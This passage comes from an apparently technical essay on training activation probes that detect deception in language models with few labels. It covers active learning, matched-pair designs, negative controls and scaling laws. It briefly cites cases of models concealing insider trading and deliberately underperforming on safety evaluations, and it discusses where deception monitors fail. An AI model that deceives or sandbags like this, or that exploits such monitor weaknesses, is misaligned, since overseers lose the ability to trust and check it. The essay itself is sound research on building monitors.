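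A probe reads thousands of activations, however, and with that many dimensions, finding one deceptive example may help very little in finding the others. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied inputs drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions, with a share p in the rarer class. They proved that an active learner choosing from a pool of m inputs can need roughly d/(p log m) labels to bring its error down to p/2. This is hardly better than random labeling unless the pool is exponentially large. In so many dimensions, any two random inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so one deceptive input barely helps the learner find the next. The learner needs about d of them before their average points clearly towards the rest.

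For d = 3,584, p = 0.005 and m = 100,000, the formula gives about 62,000 labels. This estimate is very rough because the formula leaves out constants and smaller factors. It is also probably too high for real transcripts, because their activations are far from random. Two lies about the same kind of task often have similar activations, so finding one helps the team find the other.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid the bound if it can request labels for any input, not just those in a pool. It then needs roughly 1/p + d labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a probe, though, an input is a list of activations, and no expert can tell whether a list of 3,584 numbers represents deception. The team can write new transcripts, but it can't easily control which activations they produce.

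### The disagreement coefficient

The examples so far differ in how quickly labels narrow down the set of transcripts that are still in doubt. Steve Hanneke introduced a number that measures this, the disagreement coefficient. Let h\* be the best available classifier, and consider all the classifiers that disagree with it on at most a share r of the pool. The region of disagreement contains every transcript on which at least one of them differs from h\*. The coefficient θ is the largest possible ratio between the size of this region and r:

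θ = sup P[region of disagreement at distance r] / r

For a threshold, the classifiers within distance r are the cutoffs up to r below h\* and up to r above it, so the region of disagreement has size 2r and θ = 2. For a flat boundary through the centre of a sphere, θ is at most √d. If the positive examples fill an interval in the middle of a line, θ is at least 1 divided by the interval's share of the data, or at least 200 for a share of 0.5 percent. Dasgupta's survey notes that θ is effectively only 4 once the learner has roughly located the interval, so the initial search is again the part that needs the most labels.

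The coefficient θ appears in the guarantee for a cautious rule that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. Their learner goes through the transcripts in random order. It asks for a label only if two classifiers that fit all the earlier labels disagree about the transcript, and otherwise infers the label. On data that some classifier in the class fits perfectly, the learner needs at most about θd log(1/ε) labels, while random labeling needs about d/ε. If θ is small, this is an exponential reduction, even though the learner does not search for the most informative transcripts. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains why a shrinking region helps. If two classifiers differ in error by 1 percentage point over the whole pool, and the region of disagreement covers a tenth of the pool, they differ by 10 points inside the region, so far fewer labels are needed there to show which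 is better.

This doesn't help a team with 400 labels and a probe with 3,584 weights. With so few labels, there are almost always two linear probes that fit all of them but disagree about whether the next transcript is deceptive. The cautious learner can't infer any labels, so it has to query every one, which amounts to labeling at random. The guarantee isn't encouraging either, because if we take θ to be √3,584, or about 60, and ignore constants, θd log(1/ε) is smaller than d/ε only for errors below about 0.3 percent.

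Uncertainty sampling can still rank examples in this situation, but only because the penalty on large weights selects one probe from the many that fit the labels. Early on, the probe's uncertainty therefore depends on that penalty as well as on the labels. Reducing the activations to 20 directions would help, but it carries the same risk as before.

### Noise limits the saving

So far we have assumed that some classifier fits the labels perfectly. Now let η be the error rate of the best classifier in the class, measured on the expert's labels. η is higher when the expert makes mistakes or when no linear probe can match the true boundary.

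Binary search is unreliable when labels can be wrong. If the expert is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance of seven correct answers in a row is only 48 percent, and a single early mistake can permanently send the search into the wrong half of the ranking. A learner that allows for mistakes has to collect enough labels to outvote them. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, for some distributions of data, any active learner needs on the order of (η/ε)² labels to get within ε of the best achievable error rate, η. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) strengthened the bound to dη²/ε², where d is now the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is (for linear probes, the number of weights plus one). The corresponding bound for random labeling is dη/ε².

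Beygelzimer and colleagues' proof uses a pool in which most transcripts have an obvious label. The rest, a share β, fall into d − 1 disputed kinds. Labels within each disputed kind are nearly random, deceptive with probability ½ + γ or ½ − γ, and the learner has to find out which. This takes on the order of 1/γ² labels per kind, or about d/γ² in total. They set β = 2(η + 2ε) and γ = 2ε/β, which makes the best error rate exactly η. When ε is small compared with η, d/γ² is about dη²/ε².

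An active learner can skip the obvious transcripts, but it needs as many labels on the disputed ones as a random learner does. Only a share β of the random learner's labels fall on disputed transcripts, so it needs 1/β times as many labels in total. Since β is roughly 2η, where η is the best achievable error rate, choosing examples reduces the number of labels by a factor on the order of 1/η, whatever the selection rule. If η is 25 percent because a quarter of the labels are wrong, 1/η is 4, but the saving in the construction, constants included, is a factor of slightly less than 2. If η is 1 percent, 1/η is 100.

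To get within 5 percentage points of a best error rate of 25 percent, a probe with a VC dimension of about 20 needs 500 labels if the examples are chosen well and 2,000 otherwise, according to the two formulas and again ignoring constants. A budget of 400 might therefore not be enough even with well-chosen examples.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that this limited saving is always available when there is noise. For every class of classifiers, Hanneke's algorithm removes θ from the leading term of the label count, making that term smaller than for random labeling by a factor proportional to η. This fits an earlier result in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014), which showed that when noise is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels, because the learner uses most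 of its labels to outvote errors and relatively few to search. The structure of the class matters much more when noise is low.

Dasgupta's survey includes an experiment with ten-dimensional data and a best error rate, η, of 5 percent. After 50 labels, the active learner was as accurate as a random learner after about 500, a tenfold reduction in labels where 1/η is 20. But it had no advantage until both learners reached an error of about 8 percent. The experiment also set one of the algorithm's tolerances using the true best classifier, which nobody knows in practice.

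In our pool, η depends on which transcripts it is measured over. A probe that classifies every transcript as honest is wrong about only 0.5 percent of the whole pool, so if the expert is always right, η is at most 0.005 and 1/η is at least 200, which hardly limits the saving. But suppose another probe has narrowed the search to 1,000 transcripts, about half of them deceptive, and the expert mislabels a quarter of the 1,000. For these transcripts, which the team still has to sort, 1/η is back to 4.

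### Fixed activations and a disputed boundary

A probe on fixed activations satisfies several of the theory's assumptions. Unlabeled transcripts are easy to collect, the class of classifiers is simple, and the activations don't change during labeling. Logistic regression, the usual model for a probe, can also benefit from chosen labels. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which active learning needs exponentially fewer labels than random choice.

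Probes can also reach a low error rate on some related concepts. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts when trained directly on the test distributions, which had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an error rate of about 7 percent, so 1/η is about 14.

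In the same experiments, for any one kind of conversation, the probes typically needed only 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind to achieve half of their eventual improvement. Concepts differed mainly in how well examples of one kind substituted for examples of another. If deception is similar, the team would gain little from refining the boundary within a familiar kind and much more from labeling a new kind, which is a reason to prefer BADGE or core-set selection to plain uncertainty sampling.

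Uncertainty sampling may also favour irrelevant transcripts, much as BALD favoured outliers. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2026), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, point out that a fixed representation, learned without reference to the task, can leave out information the task needs. They recommend updating the representation as labels come in. A team that only wants a detector could do that, but it doesn't suit a team that wants to know what the model represents, because it would change the activations being studied.

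The assumption most likely to fail for deception is that every transcript has a correct label, which the expert reports with occasional random errors. Dasgupta's survey calls such random errors benign and treats errors concentrated near the boundary as the difficult case, because the region of disagreement becomes noisier as it shrinks. Balcan and colleagues describe most active learning strategies as "noise seeking" for a similar reason. For deception, the transcripts near the boundary are likely to include sarcasm, role-play, half-truths and convenient omissions, which experts argue about. Uncertainty sampling may fill whole batches with these transcripts, which random sampling would rarely select.

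Collecting more labels for the same transcript won't necessarily help. Hanneke and Yang's method collects repeated labels for the same input to average out the noise, which works if the errors are random and independent. But an expert who thinks that a game of "Wrong Answers Only" counts as deception will label it that way every time. A panel of experts may disagree, but the split could simply reflect how many were labeling for knowing falsehood and how many for strategic deception.

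The team can reduce this noise by writing down its definition before anyone starts labeling. Some will remain, because a transcript may not contain enough evidence to show whether the model was being strategic. The expert could mark such transcripts as unclear, and the team could leave them out of the training set. But if a third of the 360 transcripts chosen after the seed set are unclear, 120 of the team's 400 labels will add nothing to the probe's training data.

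## Building matched inputs that separate rival explanations

Optimal design and active learning both select from existing transcripts. If every deceptive transcript in the pool was produced after an instruction to play a role, neither method can show whether a probe detects the deception or the instruction. Some researchers therefore argue that experimenters should list the possible explanations for a probe's success and then write the inputs themselves.

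### What else a probe could be tracking

A probe that separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones may track an intention to mislead, but it has several rivals to rule out:

- the falsehood of the statement, whatever its purpose
- negation, or some other feature of the grammar
- role-play
- fiction
- villainous or high-stakes vocabulary
- the instruction that told the model to lie
- how improbable the model finds the reply

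In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations for true and false statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this failure at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by training probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and testing them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

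An AUROC of 0 is more informative than one of 0.5 because it means the probe tracks something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. This could simply be whether the city and the country belong together, as they do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". More affirmative sentences would not have exposed the problem, because an affirmative sentence is true exactly when its city and country belong together.

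The probes from the middle layers handled negation well. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and a direction that ignores negation for about 10 percent. By layer 12 they were level at about 33 percent each, and in the middle layers the second one took over. The early failure was real, then, but it doesn't show that language models lack a representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes the general conclusion, and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. (It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.)

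The last rival explanation is that a probe detects how probable the model finds an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. This is harder to notice because the correct answer is usually also the one the model finds most probable. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using two sets of training pairs. The model gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one in the first set, and a much lower probability in the second. The labels marked the correct answers in both. On the same new questions, probes trained on the first set beat a baseline that picks the answer whose words the model finds most probable on average, while probes trained on the second set did worse than the baseline. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model found more probable, still beat the baseline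 at picking correct answers on two of three tests. This supports von Klinski and colleagues' suspicion that many lie detectors rely on how probable an answer is.

### Matched pairs and factorial designs

Suppose a model sells used cars and can read each car's file. A customer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the model replies, "No, never." The file lists an accident in one version of the matched pair and none in the other. The topic, tone, instructions and reply are identical, so none of them can explain a difference between the two scores.

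Matching also removes noise. Suppose that along some direction, activations vary between topics with a standard deviation of 5, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1, and deception shifts the activations by 1. Comparing 200 deceptive transcripts with 200 unrelated honest ones gives a standard error of about 0.5 for the difference, so the shift is barely detectable. With 200 matched pairs, the effect of topic cancels out within each pair and the standard error falls to 0.1.

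One rival survives, which is the change itself. The probe may simply respond to the word "accident" in the file. To rule that out, the team adds two more versions in which the model replies, "Yes, it has." A design that includes every combination of the factors is called a factorial design:

| | Reply: "No, never" | Reply: "Yes, it has" |
|---|---|---|
| File lists an accident | False | True |
| File lists no accident | True | False |

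A probe that tracks only the file or only the reply now has an AUROC of 0.5, and no weighted sum of the two does better. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the activations already contain some comparison between the reply and the file.

The team can add more factors, such as role-play or villainous vocabulary. With k yes-or-no factors there are 2ᵏ combinations, so six factors give 64, and a budget of 400 labels allows about six transcripts for each. That sounds thin, but the team estimates the effect of each factor by comparing all the transcripts that have it with all those that don't, so every transcript contributes to every estimate. If each factor z is +1 or −1 and s is the probe's score, the team fits

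s = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₖzₖ + ε

In a balanced design, the information matrix for this regression is n times the identity matrix, so the estimated effects are uncorrelated. If two factors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), and when r is 1, no number of labels can separate the two effects. For example, suppose half the transcripts in a collection are deceptive, and a role-playing instruction comes before 97.5 percent of the deceptive transcripts and 2.5 percent of the honest ones. Then r is 0.95, and the team needs about ten times as many labels to separate deception from role-play as it would with a balanced set.

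### Lies, jokes and misleading truths

The most important pair of factors is whether the statement is true and whether the speaker intends to mislead. Suppose the car has been in two accidents, and the customer asks about them:

| | Intent to mislead | No intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A lie: "No, never." | A joke the customer asked for: "No, it flies over the traffic." |
| True statement | A misleading truth: "It passed its inspection last month without a fault." | An honest answer: "Yes, twice." |

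Researchers have often trained truth probes on lists of true and false statements, such as sentences from Wikipedia and altered copies of them. Nobody is using these sentences to mislead anyone, so such a dataset has no examples of intent to deceive. A dataset of lies and honest answers does, but its false statements are exactly the ones meant to mislead, so a probe that tracks falsehood and a probe that tracks intent should flag the same examples. The two probes should differ only on false statements that aren't meant to mislead, such as jokes, and on true statements that are. A team that writes its own transcripts can include 100 examples each of lies, jokes, misleading truths and honest answers.

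Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on misleading truths. Berger trained the probes for three models on about 6,200 true and false statements, and wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each of 97 questions. For the question of what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the misleading truth is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger trained and tested one set of probes on bare statements, and the other on statements that followed a question.

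| Model | Text | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement only | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | With question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement only | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | With question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

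All three probes detected lies far more often than misleading truths when the statements appeared without the question. Adding the question narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and reversed it for Mistral. Mistral's results are weak evidence, though, because its probe was right only 61 percent of the time on ordinary statements.

A probe that tracked only falsehood would flag misleading truths about as often as honest answers, but these probes flagged misleading truths much more often. That doesn't mean they detected intent, because a statement shown without its question contains no sign of intent. Something else must have raised the scores, perhaps the odd wording of some misleading truths, such as one that describes a manta ray as appearing to fly. When the question is included, the probe may also react to a reply that doesn't answer it. Berger could test this by adding honest but off-topic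 replies.

### Designs for discriminating between models

Statisticians have a formal version of this approach. As *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) recounts, Hunter and Reiner proposed fitting two competing models to the data collected so far, then running the next experiment where the fitted models differ most. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov turned the idea into a criterion for a whole design, which they called T-optimality. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, set it out as follows. Treat one model, η₂, as true, with known parameters θ₂, and give the rival model η₁ whichever parameters θ₁ fit best. If the design ξ assigns a share ξ(x) of the observations to input x, the remaining disagreement is

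T(ξ) = min over θ₁ of Σ ξ(x) (η₁(x, θ₁) − η₂(x, θ₂))²

The T-optimal design is the one that makes T as large as possible, so that even the best version of the rival fits badly.

The four cells above make a simple example. Let i be +1 if there is intent to mislead and −1 if there isn't, and let f be +1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one. Suppose that the probe's score is really i, and that the rival explanation is a + bf. Let δ be the share of transcripts that are jokes or misleading truths, in equal numbers, with the rest split evenly between lies and honest answers. The best-fitting rival has a = 0 and b = 1 − 2δ, which gives

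T = 1 − (1 − 2δ)² = 4δ(1 − δ)

With only lies and honest answers, δ is 0 and so is T. If 2.5 percent of the transcripts are jokes or misleading truths, T is about 0.1. T reaches its maximum of 1 when δ is one half, so the balanced set is T-optimal. T falls to 0 again if the team uses only jokes and misleading truths, because then a probe that tracks truth, with b = −1, fits perfectly. The team needs all four cells unless it can rule out negative values of b in advance.

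The squared difference suits responses with constant noise. For yes-or-no responses, Atkinson and Woods point to a version that uses the Kullback-Leibler distance, a measure of how easily data from one distribution reveal that another is wrong. If the true model gives a flag probability p₂ and the rival gives p₁, the distance is

p₂ log(p₂/p₁) + (1 − p₂) log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))

Using natural logarithms, the distance is 1.76 for an input where the two models predict 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.037 for one where they predict 0.9 and 0.8. On average, one observation of the first input therefore provides as much evidence against the rival as 48 observations of the second.

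T-optimality is circular in the same way as the designs for logistic probes, because it requires a value for θ₂ in advance. Dette and colleagues stress that this is true even when both models are linear. In their example with two standard dose-response curves, a wrong guess about one parameter reduced the design's efficiency to below 15 percent for some values of another. They recommend averaging over a prior or guarding against the worst case. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) adds that when one linear model contains the other, T-optimal designs usually have too few distinct inputs to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. The team could then reject the smaller model without being able to fit the larger one. The method also compares only the models on the list, so it offers no protection against an explanation that nobody has thought of.

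### Searching for inputs that two classifiers dispute

If the rivals are trained classifiers, a computer can search for inputs on which they disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) did this for neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Nearly all of the nine networks classified ordinary digits alike, so these digits couldn't show which network was most like human vision. The researchers therefore started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one network confidently classified the image as a 7 and another as a 3. At least one of the two must be wrong about such an image.

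For two deception probes that give probabilities p_A and p_B, their score for how controversial a transcript is reduces to

c = min(p_A, 1 − p_B)

If probe A gives 0.95 and probe B gives 0.10, c is 0.90. If both give 0.5, c is 0.5, below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. Uncertainty sampling, by contrast, would rank that transcript first. The team can compute c for all 100,000 transcripts without any labels, then send the expert only the most controversial ones.

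Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A network that models what each digit looks like predicted their judgements best, while most of the networks trained only to tell digits apart did much worse. None of the nine networks matched human judgements as well as people matched one another.

This method needs two classifiers that rely on different properties, and ordinary training may not produce them. If falsehood and intent coincide in the training data, ten probes trained on random resamples may all detect falsehood, and query by committee will find few examples on which they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Its method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to fit the labelled examples, but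 training also penalises mutual information (how much one prediction reveals about another) between the heads' predictions on unlabelled data. One head may then classify by animal and another by background. The researchers next ask for labels where the heads disagree most, such as on a cow in the desert, and keep the head that gets the most right.

They tested this on photographs of birds, with a training set in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background where each method was least accurate, this method was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels from the disputed examples to choose between the members of an ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0 percent, so most of the benefit came from making the heads differ. With 4 extra labels, the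 method also beat two others that used 128. It did worse than an older method on a dataset of faces where the confound was only partial, reaching 55 percent on the worst group, compared with 81 percent for the older method, which used confound labels to choose its settings.

A deception team could train the heads on lies and honest answers, and use the pool as the unlabelled data. This works only if the pool contains transcripts for which the rival explanations predict different labels. Another problem is that, with 3,584 weights, two probes can fit 400 labels and still differ elsewhere in thousands of ways, most of which match none of the named rivals. The team would probably do better to train one probe for each named rival, then search for transcripts on which those probes disagree.

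### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

The best-known deception probes come from matched pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed simple factual statements after each of two instructions, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The model didn't write the statements, so they are off-policy text. The probe learns to use the activations on the statement to predict which instruction came before it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the training leaves out each statement's last five tokens, so a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" breaks off before it becomes true or false.

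This design rules out falsehood as an explanation, but only the instruction differs, so the training data can't separate an intention to deceive from an instruction to deceive. The evidence for intent comes from tests in other settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats, and it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses from Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that merely recognised the wording of the training instruction could hardly have caught so many.

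A broader rival explanation is that the probe may track situations that call for deception, whether or not the model deceives. Natarajan and colleagues describe a case that fits. The model was told to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about telling outright lies classified it correctly.

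Natarajan and colleagues then ran what amounts to a factorial experiment on the probes themselves. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among the factors that produced it, gave these shares:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
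| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent and not the content of the statements. Their results support the claim about content better than the claim about intent, because the instruction pair would also account for most of the variation if a probe tracked only the wording or tone of its training instruction. The share of variation due to each factor also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. Their instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery, while the sets of statements varied in subject and sentence structure but all concerned plain facts. The results still give a team with 400 labels a reason to use them on varied instructions before varied facts.

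The researchers next compared probes on ten deception datasets. The probe built from the standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate validation examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each dataset from a set that targeted specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, the mean rose to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset where models under pressure contradict facts they know.

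The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same data they scored it on. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked it on the other half, where it came first 45 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of 16 types of deception. The probe trained for each type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 and ranked among the top three on 8, where chance would give 3. Matching a probe to a type of deception therefore has some benefit, but only if the team knows which type to expect.

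### Controls that should fail

A probe that measures what it is supposed to measure should fail when that property is absent. Researchers check this with negative controls.

In a control task, researchers keep the inputs but replace the labels with arbitrary ones. They could toss a coin for each topic, so that, for example, every transcript about cars is labeled positive and every transcript about hotels negative. They have no reason to expect the model to represent this division. If a probe still predicts the labels of new transcripts about cars and hotels, it has learned the division from its training labels, and it could have learned the real labels in the same way. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is therefore more informative than either accuracy alone.

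A second control replaces the model with a network of the same shape but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a brain scanner and standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper applied a simple probe to a language model with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences. The probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, because random activations still carry information about the words. In the paper's tests, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank considerably once probes had to beat a randomised network. This control would also help with the car example, because a random network computes thousands of nonlinear combinations of the file and the reply. These may let a linear probe compare the two to some extent, even if the original model never learned to.

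The team can also deliberately train a probe on the wrong target. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with horse detectors trained without any examples of horses. The deliberately wrong probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the ordinary ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. For deception, the team would collect honest transcripts that its probe wrongly flags, use them as the positive examples for a second probe, and test how well the second probe detects real deception. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe probably relies on whatever the false alarms have in common.

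Gupta and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to detect deceptive intent should test the probe on false statements made without that intent, such as sarcasm and honest mistakes. Besides the games and stage lines mentioned earlier, their own tests include translations of someone else's lie and characters, such as a medieval peasant, whose role includes false beliefs. Whether role-play counts as deception is disputed. Natarajan and colleagues included seven control pairs for jokes, role-play, ignorance and similar behaviour. The scores of the probes for these pairs formed a separate cluster from those of the deception probes, which is moderately good evidence that the deception probes share something more specific than an unusual instruction.

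### Are constructed inputs too artificial?

One objection to matched inputs is that they are unlike the inputs a model receives in use. Customers don't ask a car dealer's chatbot the same question four times with one word changed in the file. A model may also process a lie it was instructed to tell quite differently from one it tells without instruction. A probe could therefore pass every constructed test and miss deception in real use, or fail on inputs it would never receive. Similarly, Golan and colleagues found that the two kinds of network that best predicted human judgements over the whole set of images did worse than the others on ordinary digits.

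They argue that natural images, though they will always be necessary, aren't enough. A network with many parameters can match human labels on familiar images for the wrong reasons, and more images of the same kind won't reveal this. Similarly, a probe trained only on lies told on instruction can match its labels for the wrong reasons, and more lies of that kind won't reveal the problem.

This reply is convincing when the question is what a probe tracks. The claim that a probe tracks intent rather than falsehood implies that it should flag misleading truths and ignore requested jokes, even when these were written for the test. Failing this test on otherwise ordinary text is strong evidence against the claim. Passing is weaker evidence for it, because the result may not carry over to deception in the wild. The reply is much weaker for a team that only wants a detector, because a confound does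 no harm if it holds in every transcript the detector is used on.

The team can also make its inputs less artificial. It can search the pool for natural transcripts on which rival probes disagree, or it can vary the file, the incentive and the instruction, let the model write its own replies, and have the expert sort them into cells. Some cells may fill slowly if the model rarely misleads anyone unprompted. Writing everything by hand also takes a lot of work. Berger wrote two of the three answers to each question and had to drop 8 of the original 105 questions as unsuitable, and that set varied only the type of answer. Researchers who want many factors and thousands of examples have begun to generate matched pairs by machine, in one case with about a million labels.

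## Labelling many varied examples by machine

The methods so far are all meant to get more out of each expert label, because those labels are scarce. A language model can write or label a transcript in seconds, so a team can instead produce a very large and varied set of examples, accept some mistakes, and worry much less about which examples to include.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the best quantitative evidence for this plan. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models with 32 to a million labels, and their results show how quickly a probe improves as labels are added. The results are weaker evidence that careful selection is unnecessary, because Wu and Wei designed their examples very carefully.

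### Six sets of matched pairs

Each of their six datasets consists of matched pairs:

| Dataset | What the two texts share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The start of a factual statement | The right or the wrong ending |
| Sycophancy | The user's wording and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a reply | The policy clause shown with it |
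| General harm | Much of a request's wording | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | Text that presses the model to comply | Whether the request inside is harmful |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or similar document | Whether the instruction hidden in it is harmful |

A script, rather than an expert, labelled the truth statements. It took facts from a public database, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and made a false version of each by substituting another person's answer, here the Marine Corps. For sycophancy, Wu and Wei kept only the facts that a very small model could already judge correctly, so that agreeing with the false version would contradict a fact the models could be expected to have learned.

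Claude wrote about 520,000 pairs for general harm, and its word choices introduced confounds. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896, while for "own" the imbalance was 14,815 pairs in the other direction. A program kept a running count of such words so that later pairs could use them on the opposite side, and a final round of edits roughly halved both imbalances. A probe trained on half a million pairs could well exploit a habit like this, even though a person writing a few hundred pairs by hand would hardly notice it.

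Matching was necessary because existing safety datasets were too easy. On 14 public datasets, a classifier that used only the presence of words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of them, a probe reached 0.90 with 32 labels. The probe might only be detecting vocabulary, but anyone who plotted its performance against the number of labels on such data would conclude that a few dozen are enough.

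### How error falls with model size and labels

Wu and Wei measured error as E = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance level and 0 is perfect. Their single-layer probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token. Their all-layer probe uses activations from every layer at every token, and a text's score is its highest smoothed token score.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth judgement fell steadily as models grew. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 0.18 for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (0.5B), and 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion (72B). A power law fits the seven models well:

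E(N) = A N⁻ᵅ

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the predicted error for a one-billion-parameter model, and α sets how fast the error falls as models grow. The fitted values are A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2⁻⁰·²², or about 0.86. E(N) is the error that remains however many labels the team adds.

The other law describes how the error approaches that floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

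E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The factor 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between guessing and the floor, and the fraction after it is the share of that gap that remains. This share is 1 when there are no labels and one half when D√N = B, so the constant B determines how many labels a probe needs. For truth judgement on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400. Because D is multiplied by √N, a larger model needs fewer labels to close the same share of the gap. When Wu and Wei fitted the seven models separately, closing half the gap took 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model.

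The number of weights in a probe is evidently a poor guide to how many labels it needs. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest model and 655,360 on the largest, about 30 times as many, yet it needed far fewer labels on the largest. This is surprising if we think of labels as equations and weights as unknowns, because more unknowns normally require more equations. Larger models probably represent truth in a way that is easier to read off, so many different settings of the weights work.

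### What 400 labels would achieve

Suppose a team studies the 72B model. Its exact size is 72.7 billion parameters, so √N is 8.53 and the floor is 0.15 × 72.7⁻⁰·²² = 0.058. With 400 labels, D√N is about 3,410 and the formula gives

E = 0.058 + 0.442 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 3,410) ≈ 0.28

With 5,000 labels, D√N is about 42,600 and

E = 0.058 + 0.442 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 42,600) ≈ 0.09

The AUROC therefore rises from 0.72 to 0.91. The 0.72 is too low because the formula uses a single value of B for all seven models, which puts the halfway point for the 72B model at 400 labels instead of 240. The measured error was already down to 0.20 at about 480 labels, where the formula predicts 0.26. At 2,900 labels, the measured error was 0.10 and the formula predicts 0.11, so the estimate for 5,000 labels is more trustworthy.

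For 400 chosen labels to match 5,000 random ones, each would have to be worth 12.5 random labels. The active learner in Dasgupta's ten-dimensional experiment reduced the number of labels needed tenfold, under conditions that suited it. If machine labels are cheap and nearly as accurate as an expert's, producing 5,000 of them looks like a safer way to get a good probe than carefully choosing 400 examples.

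A team that has only 400 labels should use the simpler probe. On the 72B model, the single-layer probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's when both had 32 labels, and the all-layer probe didn't overtake it until about 10,000. On the 7B model, whose layers have 3,584 activations each, the fitted curve for the single-layer probe reaches its halfway point at 99 labels. By 400 labels it has closed about 70 percent of the gap. (That curve has an extra constant, because this probe improves more gradually.)

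These figures apply when half of the labelled examples are positive, as in all six datasets. They don't apply to 400 random transcripts from our pool, of which only about two would be deceptive. Much of the benefit of machine-made data may come from having as many positive examples as the team wants.

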